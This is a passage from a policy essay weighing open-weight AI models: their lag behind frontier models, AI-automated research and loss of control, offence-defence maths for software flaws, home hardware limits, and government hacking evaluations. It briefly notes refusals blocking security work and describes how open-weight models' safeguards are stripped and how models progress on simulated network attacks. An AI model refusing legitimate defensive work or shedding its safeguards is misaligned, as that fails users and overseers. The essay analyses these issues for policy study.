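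The estimate of a twofold speed-up is uncertain. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR also had to let Anthropic redact non-public information, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the evidence behind the finding.

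Faster research does not amount to loss of control either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Experts disagree about where faster research leads. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and describes two camps. One expects a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to understand or control, and the other sees AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software. Piper's *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic mean what they say about handing most of the work of building AI to AI within about two years.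 This would reduce human oversight by design, and Piper would regulate the firms that are spending billions on it.

Faster research at the frontier could also make the buffer longer or shorter, depending on who benefits. Suppose that open-weight models are four months behind and keep improving at the old pace, while the frontier starts to move r times as fast. After a year, the open-weight models reach a level that the old frontier pace would have reached in 8 months and the new pace reached in 8/r. The lag is then

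12 − 8/r months

With r = 2, the lag grows from four months to eight, and with r = 1.4, it grows to a little over six. But if the developers of open-weight models also use AI to double their pace, they close the same gap in ability in half the time, and the lag shrinks to two months. Defenders would then have half as much time for each new danger, and new dangers would come twice as often.

The available comparisons don't settle whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is widening or narrowing. danielms thinks it is probably widening, while Hedlin writes that it is narrowing. Both may be right, because danielms compares open-weight models with the models that companies use internally, and Hedlin compares them with the best closed models generally. The gap between models that people can get matters more for misuse, while the internal models matter more for AI-accelerated research.

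The access effect applies to this danger too. Pilz and colleagues note that even if the leading developers recognised that a model was uncontrollable and didn't deploy it, falling costs would let more and more people build one like it. A pause at the frontier would therefore also only delay the danger, though probably for longer, since each follower would need its own large cluster. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more hopeful. It argues that if frontier companies did manage to align their models, meaning to make them reliably pursue what people intend, they would have about six months to warn everyone and prepare before an open-weight model became dangerous in the same way. That argument depends on solving alignment, which the post says nobody currently knows how to do.

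Even so, home computers affect this part of the case for control least, because the controls it needs apply to large clusters and the few companies that own them. Toner makes the same distinction about chip export controls, which can't stop someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement but could limit how many organisations can build a cluster with hundreds of thousands.

### Stricter rules before release

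The third argument is that the spread of capable models is a reason for more control. Its best-known source is Bostrom's vulnerable-world hypothesis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. A nuclear bomb that was easy to make would be a black ball. Bostrom defines such devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

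A technology that is harder to use can be as dangerous as an easier one if it is more destructive. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but probably not if in that year they could make a pathogen that kills billions. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because some technologies would need just one willing user. He therefore relies on policing, with global governance to make every state do it.

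Bostrom is writing about technology in general, but the reasoning extends to open-weight models. A government has to watch one developer before a release but would have to watch everybody with a suitable computer afterwards, so even someone who dislikes surveillance has a reason to want strict rules beforehand. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine, which is much like offering a closed model through an API.

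Bostrom regards the hypothesis behind this argument as an open question. He also doubts that secrecy lasts, since others will rediscover what one person withholds, and calls censorship a stopgap at best. The benefit is again mostly delay, which can matter a lot if it lets a protective technology arrive before the dangerous one.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went further in 2025 with a strategy for keeping AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious actors. As Toner summarises it, governments would track advanced chips to stop them spreading, developers would secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make the models less useful for attacks. She doesn't object to any of these measures as part of a wider strategy, only to trying to make them hold forever. She adds that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out to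 want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

The nonprofit SaferAI recently gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

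A model's refusals are a weak basis for a release rule, since users can remove them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A useful rule would have to address what a model can do, either by keeping the weights of a dangerous model private or by making the developer leave the dangerous ability out. The hospital example also supports a delay better than a permanent ban, because a hospital that can't change its systems in a week might well manage it in six months.

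### One unwilling country

A release rule has to cover every developer who could publish an equivalent model, and at present hardly any rule does. Transformer notes that developers of open-weight models decide for themselves when to publish, without shared standards. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly excludes open ones. Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so an American rule wouldn't bind the companies that matter most. For a biological black ball, Bostrom considers it unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary safeguards.

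An ability becomes public as soon as any capable developer, in any country, publishes it, so a permanent ban fails if even one country with such developers refuses to join. But if American companies are four to seven months ahead, temporarily stopping them from publishing their best models would still largely work, because it would delay public access until that country's developers caught up. After that, withholding an equivalent model achieves almost nothing.

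Voluntary limits have the same weakness. DeepSeek measures its models against the strongest existing open-weight model, so once a less cautious competitor releases a stronger one, DeepSeek can do the same without breaking its promise.

Getting every country to agree would be slow and expensive. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as the second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts. Hedlin proposes that the United States compete by making safer open-weight models a national priority. That might give it more influence over what people download, but anyone who wanted an unsafe model could still use an existing one. Governments could also use export controls, which Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks can still work at the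 right chokepoints.

### The cost to privacy

If capable weights are already public, the remaining option is to supervise the people who run them. Bostrom describes a thorough form of supervision, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings live and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The authorities wouldn't have to break encryption, because they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

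Monitoring a locally run model as closely as a provider can monitor a hosted one would require something like the last part. A government would have to look inside private computers, and nearly all of what it found would be harmless. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and make people more guarded and conventional, and he declines to judge whether it would be worth having overall. But he argues that waiting for a clear danger could be too late, since the system would take years to build and there might be only days of warning. A government could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but the next government might turn it on.

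This objection is much stronger against supervising homes than against rules for developers, because inspecting a company's datacentre reveals little about anyone's private life. But rules for developers don't affect models that people have already downloaded, so anyone who wants to control those too has to justify surveillance. Nothing yet known about local models suggests harm close to the scale that Bostrom had in mind. Toner also thinks that loose talk of nonproliferation damages the case for modest delays, because some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance and listeners may assume that everyone means the same.

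### Who gains from control

Control also leaves the strongest models with a few companies and the governments that oversee them. Bostrom admits that if a bad enough ideology or interest group captured global governance, there might be no rival left to show that things could be better. A milder version of this problem already exists, since Anthropic has models that outsiders can't use and decided which of METR's evidence about them the public could see.

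How much a rule concentrates power depends on what it restricts. A rule that lets only a few licensed companies publish or sell capable models protects those companies from competition. The proposals from danielms and Piper would instead restrain the most powerful companies, by limiting how fast they may automate their own research or by requiring them to admit inspectors.

The same difference helps in assessing the suspicion that safety is a cover for commercial interest. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. The Next Web reports that Anthropic used to object to open-weight models mainly over intellectual property and now names safety as its main worry. Anthropic may have changed its mind as models became more dangerous,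 or it may have changed tactics, and the timing fits both explanations.

Some arguments for restriction are economic. The policy analyst Dean Ball fears that free models will destroy the investment that pays for frontier research. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) replies that customers will keep paying for the frontier if it really is far ahead and valuable, and that if they switch to something free, that is ordinary competition. This is a good answer to the complaint about lost revenue, but it doesn't address the risk of misuse, which falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

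Every side of this debate has interested parties, as Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and its chief executive defends them, while Anthropic sells closed models and warns about open ones. These motives are a reason to check both companies' claims. Anyone with suitable hardware can test what GLM-5.3 can do, but only people whom Anthropic admits can test its internal models. A government that wants to regulate frontier models on better evidence than the companies' own word will therefore first need the power to inspect them.

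## The case that defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can download the same models as attackers. A company can use a model to find flaws in its own code before a criminal does, and a volunteer who maintains free software can do the same without asking anyone for access. If this helps defenders as much as attackers, the spread of capable models adds little danger overall, and restrictions may do harm by keeping good tools from people who would use them well. The argument depends on defensive parity, which means that defenders have tools as good as the attackers' and can use them as quickly. Publishing a model's weights helps defenders get the tools but does little to help them act faster.

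The dispute is over the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend, given what each side spends. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the phrase for the likelihood of an attack or the extent of the damage, and questions the value of declaring one side the winner. For open-weight models, a more useful question is how the balance changes when both sides get better tools at once.

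### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers often gain at first and defenders later. They compare this to building a wall along a border. Half the wall achieves little because an army can go round it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might well have done better.

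Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. A program has N flaws, of which an attacker finds A and a defender finds D, both at random. The defender fixes every flaw found. The attacker can then use only the flaws that the defender missed, which are zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software. Since the defender misses a share (N − D)/N of all flaws, the attacker can expect to have

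A × (N − D)/N

of them. Take a program with 100 flaws. If each side finds 10%, the defender will on average have fixed one of the attacker's ten, which leaves 9. If each finds 50%, the attacker has 25 left. If each finds 95%, the attacker has found nearly everything, but so has the defender, and only about 5 are left.

If each side finds a share p of 100 flaws, the attacker is left with 100 × p(1 − p) usable flaws, a number that rises until p reaches 50% and then falls. At low levels the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds stays usable. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. At high levels the defender finds so many flaws that few are left to exploit, which they call defensive saturation. Starting from 10%, both sides would have to find more than 90% before the attacker had fewer usable flaws than at the start.

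The mathematical model assumes that the two searches are independent, that nobody adds new flaws and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. Relaxing these assumptions can change the numbers considerably, but the basic pattern remains. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender gains. When each side finds 50% of the flaws, a correlation of 0.5 between the searches would cut the attacker's usable flaws from 25 to 12.5. This supports the case for open-weight models, since two people running the same AI model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. An attacker can still run the AI model for longer, or point it at parts of the program that the defender neglected.

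New code is the bigger difficulty, because defenders come out ahead in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than developers add them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. A million carefully reviewed new lines would therefore contain between 30 and 2,000 bugs, though only some bugs are security flaws. If AI speeds up the writing of code, it could add flaws as fast as AI helps defenders find them.

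Some contests never turn in the defender's favour. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a ship under missile attack, A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets through has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)<sup>D/A</sup>

Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, each interceptor works 70% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits. Then 9 of 100 missiles hit the ship. If both sides double their numbers, 18 of 200 do, and the ship can't saturate the sky with interceptors to stop them all. Software is more promising for defenders because the number of flaws is limited and a fixed flaw stays fixed. Biology may be closer to the missile case.

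### Fixes that never arrive

In the model, a flaw stops being a danger as soon as the defender finds it. In practice somebody has to write a fix, and the people who run the software have to install it. If a share q of the fixes reaches a given machine, the attacker's usable flaws on that machine become 100 × p(1 − pq). The results change a lot:

| Share of flaws each side finds | All fixes installed | 90% installed | Half installed | None installed |
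|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 | 50.0 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 13.8 | 49.9 | 95.0 |

The attacker's total peaks when p equals 1/(2q). If half the fixes or fewer are installed, that point is at or above 100%, so any improvement in tools that both sides share raises the attacker's total. The table also favours defenders, because it ignores the fact that a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. If attackers learn of every flaw the defender fixes, the half-installed column becomes 14, 50 and 52.

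The time it takes to fix flaws varies widely between products. A later RAND report on the cost of maintaining cyber weapons found that minor software updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Ablon and Bogart found that specialists working before today's AI needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. They also describe "immortal" flaws, in products whose makers no longer issue updates. Many household devices connected to the internet cannot receive fixes at all. The last column of the table applies to these products, and every improvement in finding flaws in them helps attackers.

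The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with the browser's makers that AI now favours defenders, assuming they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. A browser that updates itself meets that condition about as well as any software does, but a factory controller that gets two updates a year doesn't.

### Few flaws or very many

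How much a defender gains from searching also depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose each side can find 50. If there are 100 in total, the defender will have fixed half of the flaws the attacker finds, leaving 25. If there are 10,000, the two sides will hardly ever find the same flaw, and the attacker can still use nearly all 50.

Security experts argued about this in 2014, when the question was whether the US government should disclose the flaws it discovered or keep them for spying. Geer (2014), in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, argued that removing one flaw from six is a clear improvement, while removing one from six thousand makes no noticeable difference. Geer thought flaws were sparse enough for the government to outbid everyone else, buy them all and publish them. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, thought they were plentiful but that some were much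 easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. If flaws are like this, people will keep finding the same ones, and fixing those is worthwhile even though many others remain.

Ablon and Bogart had better data than most people in this debate, because a private group of exploit developers let them study more than 200 of its zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that an exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock in a typical year, under 1% over 90 days, and 40% over all 14 years.

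If the risk of discovery were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean a risk of about 13.5% a year, more than twice the reported 5.7%. The 5.7% figure is a median over separate one-year periods, and the stock seems to include exploits whose status the researchers couldn't determine, which probably explains part of the difference. Other evidence also suggests faster discovery. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that people independently rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws in the study's data, and 21.9% of those in Android. The head of Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells zero-days, told Motherboard that the average life of a zero-day was closer to one year.

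In the flaw-pool model, the chance that defenders have found a given flaw held by an attacker equals the share of all flaws they have found. Figures from Ablon and Bogart and from Herr and colleagues put that share well below half after a year. If flaws had an average life of one year and a constant risk of discovery, it would be about 63%. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that, before the present generation of AI, software was on the rising part of the curve, where better tools for both sides help attackers. Eric Rescorla reached a similar view in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), arguing that looking for flaws did little to stop attackers because they were unlikely to rediscover what defenders found. Ablon and Bogart also concluded that offence might have the advantage.

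Their data can't show why rediscovery was so rare. They suggest that flaws may be very numerous, very hard to find, or both. If flaws are very numerous, even a large improvement in search finds only a small share of them. If they are few but hard to find, a good enough model could find nearly all of them and move software quickly to the falling part of the curve.

*The zero-days are numbered* (2026), from Firefox's maker Mozilla, states that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. It argues that attackers had an advantage because only human experts could find some flaws. An attacker could pay an expert to spend months looking for a single flaw, but a defender could not afford to have the whole program searched that way. That advantage shrinks once a machine can find everything an expert can. Mozilla has seen no flaw from AI that an elite researcher couldn't have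 found, and takes this as a sign that better models won't uncover entirely new kinds. It also warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, which would weaken the argument.

### Resilience and defensive acceleration

In two essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose policies that rest on the hope that defenders can prevail. In the first, they make resilience the main response to catastrophic risk from AI, with measures such as monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving each program or user only the access they need. In the later essay, they argue that investing in resilience is more urgent than restricting access, because restrictions gain a few months at most.

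Such measures can work even where the flaw-pool model is discouraging. The model counts the flaws that an attacker can use, but people care about the damage. If a break-in at one desk can't spread to the rest of a hospital, usable flaws do less harm, including those that nobody has found yet. Ablon and Bogart similarly advised defenders to assume that attackers will get in and to design their systems to contain the damage.

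Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that protect people, including in cybersecurity and against disease, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. He calls this "d/acc", in which the d can mean defensive, decentralised or differential and the rest is short for acceleration. He made the proposal in *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay from November 2023 that, according to Fortune, replied to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin thinks AI differs from other technologies and deserves unusual care, but Unchained quotes him objecting to plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". That objection also applies to leaving the strongest models with a few companies.

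In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin added that attackers can have the advantage in some fields without disaster, because defenders' advantages in other fields can make up for it. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but did not clearly make war as a whole easier for attackers. This argument is plausible when the same opponents meet in several fields at once, but less reassuring when the fields are separate, since secure software would not protect anyone from a pathogen.

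Neither policy helps much in deciding whether to publish a particular model's weights. A government can pay for better hospital software and also ask developers to hold back their strongest models for a time, as Toner recommends. The two policies become an argument against control only if restrictions hinder defence, as some supporters of open-weight models say they already do.

### An open shield

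Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after guardrails prevented American frontier models from helping. Investigating an attack involves reading malicious code and working out what it does, and requests for help with this look much like an attacker's. A hosted model that refuses them can fail defenders when they most need help. Someone with the weights can remove the refusals, which gives a locally run model a real advantage for this kind of work.

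Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes more broadly that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. That would be true if they all relied on the same flaw as the first. In The Next Web, SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls the claim overstated because attackers change their methods.

Z.ai made a similar argument when it announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws. The company wrote that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. It gave selected security partners early access, delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public.

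Older arguments about publishing code support the view that openness can help defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's view that open code helps defenders more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and programmers can repair the ones outsiders report. An army has less to learn from outsiders, so it keeps the location of its minefields secret. If ten volunteers each independently find 20% of a program's flaws, together they find 89%, and one fix serves every user. Ten attackers working the same way would also find 89%, but only about 10 flaws in 100 would be known to them and missed by the volunteers, compared with 16 when one volunteer faces one attacker. If all twenty people use the same model, their finds will overlap more and the totals will be lower.

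But much of Z.ai's shield doesn't require public weights. A company can scan open-source projects with a closed model, and restricted programmes can admit volunteers as well as large firms. Public weights add most for defenders who are left out of those programmes, can't send private code to another company, or need to do work that hosted models refuse.

The flaw-pool model also gives a reason to let defenders have a new AI model first. If the defender can already find 50% of the flaws while attackers still find 10%, attackers are left with 5. Giving both sides the same model at once raises that to 25. Z.ai's two-week delay follows this logic, but two weeks is shorter than the average interval between updates for phones, let alone industrial controllers. A longer delay would give more fixes time to reach devices, but it would also keep the model from everyone without early access for longer.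 Whether an open release helps defence therefore depends partly on how many maintainers of important software already have access to an equally good model.

### The attacker chooses the target

Counting usable flaws understates the defender's problem, because an attacker may need only one. If both sides find 95% of 100 flaws, the attacker can expect about 5 usable flaws and has a more than 99% chance of at least one. If both find 99%, the chance is still 63%, and it falls below 10% only when both find 99.9%. The last few flaws also take the most effort to find, since testing brings diminishing returns once the obvious ones are gone.

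Defenders can improve these odds by building in layers. Firefox runs each website in a separate compartment, so an attacker needs one flaw in the code that displays pages and another in the compartment itself. If the 100 flaws are split evenly between these two layers and both sides find 99% of them, the attacker's chance of success drops from 63% to about 15%. This kind of containment can reduce the risk as much as a lot of extra searching would, and its benefit doesn't depend on who has the best model.

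The other difficulty is that "the defender" in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model stands for everyone with an interest in fixing a program. Real defenders range from large companies with security teams to small hospitals and town councils with hardly any staff for this work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about the smaller organisations, which adopt new technology late. It points out that the promise of eventual saturation assumes that companies will invest in defence. Attackers gain if they spend more while a defender spends nothing.

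An attacker looking for money can pick the weakest of these organisations, so average security is a poor guide to how many will suffer. If 950 out of 1,000 install every fix within a week, attackers can still look for the other 50, and AI makes them easier to find. Better models don't solve the shortage of people either. Mozilla's team worked around the clock for weeks to deal with the flaws AI had found, and it advises others to be ready to set aside everything else. A hospital with two technicians can't do that, and it usually has to wait for its suppliers to write the fixes.

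Tools that help defenders can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of software that finds flaws, and describes how to tip the balance towards safety as an open question. Attackers have much less use for tools that write and test fixes, install them automatically or limit how far a break-in can spread. A small hospital would gain more from these tools than from another program that lists the flaws in its systems, and developers could supply them through a hosted service or a locally run model.

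## How capable the models on home computers are

A computer's memory determines which models its owner can run, and its speed determines how much work an attacker or a defender can get out of them. Most comparisons between open-weight and closed models involve systems that no home computer can run properly, so a finding that open-weight models are four months behind closed ones doesn't mean that the models on home computers are only four months behind.

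### What fits in memory

To find how much memory a model's weights need, multiply the number of parameters by the bits per parameter and divide by eight, the number of bits in a byte. At four bits, each parameter takes up half a byte:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at four bits | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large model for a gaming PC | 32 billion | 16 GB | Gaming GPU |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | High-memory desktop |
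| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 350 GB | Server |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | Cluster of servers |

The figure for the full GLM-5.3 comes from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The two GLM models are easy to confuse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, for example, describes the weights Z.ai released as a 320-billion-parameter model, which is the size of GLM-5.3-Flash. The difference matters because only Flash, the smaller model, is a realistic choice for a home.

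Actual files are somewhat larger than the sizes in the table, because quantised versions usually keep some weights at more than four bits. Unsloth's four-bit copy of GLM-5.3-Flash takes about 200 GB instead of 160. That is too large for a 128 GB desktop, which needs the three-bit copy.

The weights also have to share the memory. Epoch AI worked out in August 2025 what a gaming GPU could hold, using

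memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

The cache stores intermediate results for the text the model has read and written so far, so they don't have to be recomputed for every new token. Epoch allowed 6.6 GiB for the cache, based on a text of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for overhead. (A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) Nvidia's RTX 5090, sold as a 32 GB card, has 29.8 GiB, which leaves about 21 GiB for the weights. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, a typical figure for four-bit files, that is enough for roughly 40 billion parameters. The previous card, the 24 GB RTX 4090, has room for about 27 billion.

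Longer texts reduce these limits considerably. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would increase the cache to 15 GiB. By the same formula, the RTX 5090 would have room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Running several copies of a model at once would also exhaust the memory. With a 32-billion-parameter model loaded, the card has space for one 8,000-token cache but not two. There are ways to shrink the cache, so these are not hard limits, but they could still matter for an automated attack on a company's network, which involves a lot of text.

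The RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 when Epoch made its estimate. At that price, five cards would provide the 160 GB listed in the table for up to $12,500, excluding the rest of the computer. An expensive high-memory desktop costs about the same. Kimi K3 would need 49 cards, at a cost of more than $120,000. A private buyer is unlikely to spend that much on a home computer, but a criminal group or a small company might.

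### The lag on a gaming GPU

Epoch estimates that a single gaming GPU can run models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared the best models that fitted on the leading gaming GPU of their time with the best models of any kind. For each of four measures, Epoch fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and calculated the average distance between the lines in months.

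On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the home models were 7.4 months behind. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a broader range of knowledge and reasoning, the lag was 7.3 months. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. The first three results are not fully independent, because the combined score includes GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

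Epoch's data make it possible to follow the progress of home models on GPQA-Diamond and to find a leading closed model with nearly the same score:

| Model that fits a gaming GPU | Score | Closed model with a similar score | Score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | 36% | Claude 2 (July 2023) | 35% | 11 months |
| Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024) | 47% | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 47% | 7 months |
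| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025) | 62% | o1-mini (September 2024) | 62% | 4 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 74% | o1 (December 2024) | 75% | 7 months |

The scores of models that fit on one card doubled in just over a year, while the size of those models hardly changed. Distillation accounts for part of this. The third model in the table, for example, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. But frontier models improved too. xAI released Grok 4, which scored 87%, six days before LG released EXAONE 4.0.

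LM Arena gives the longest lag, although the difference in quality behind it sounds small. In August 2025 the best home model in Epoch's data had a rating of 1,382 and GPT-5 had 1,461. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model that is d points behind should win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>)

With d = 79, this is about 39%, so users would still have preferred the home model's answer in about two of every five comparisons. But many of the questions people ask a chatbot are easy enough for both models, so a test made up of them is weak evidence of which model would be better at breaking into a network.

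Epoch warns that the real lag may be longer than its figures, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found something similar in a much larger model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Developers can't have tuned their models for PortBench, because nobody outside CAISI has seen it. Its tasks are also longer and harder than multiple-choice questions, which probably explains some of the difference, but either explanation suggests that the public tests understate the gap.

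However, Epoch counted only models that fit entirely in the GPU's memory. It expects that including larger models, run more slowly or quantised more heavily, would shorten the lag modestly.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, allows a more recent estimate. It includes Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026. Epoch lists it as a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, so its weights would take about 17.5 GB at four bits per parameter. It scored 144.9, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 (147.3). That puts it 10 to 12 months behind the frontier, at the upper end of the earlier range. The estimate rests on one model, whose score has a wide margin of error (141.0 to 151.4), and a quantised copy at home would probably do slightly worse than the hosted version. Still, the result provides no evidence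 that gaming PCs have been catching up with the frontier since 2025.

High-memory desktops seem to do better. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which needs about 118 GB at four bits, scored 145.8 on the same index in July 2025. That score also falls between those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which were then only three to five months old. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which needs about 60 GB, was at least six months behind the frontier when it came out a few days later. On this evidence, the extra memory may shorten the lag by several months.

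### Larger open-weight models

The shorter lags reported in the news are mostly for models that need a server. Epoch's average lag of four months since January 2026 is for the most capable open-weight models of any size. The average gap on its index was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so measured by OpenAI's own progress, the lag looks about twice as long. The lag also varies by model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which were then eight and five months old.

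Tests of hacking ability give similar results. In July 2026 AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled code does. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

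AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and stalled around step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best models for hacking even when new.

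Both open-weight models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Judging home models by short tests is still risky, since if large open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer, small ones may well fall behind even more.

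Kimi K3 was the next open-weight model to take the lead. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, compared with six and seven for two closed models. This one success suggests that Kimi K3 could take over a small, badly protected network if someone gave it a way in. It doesn't show that the model could do the same to a well-run company, because the simulated network has no defenders who respond and no penalty for a noisy attack.

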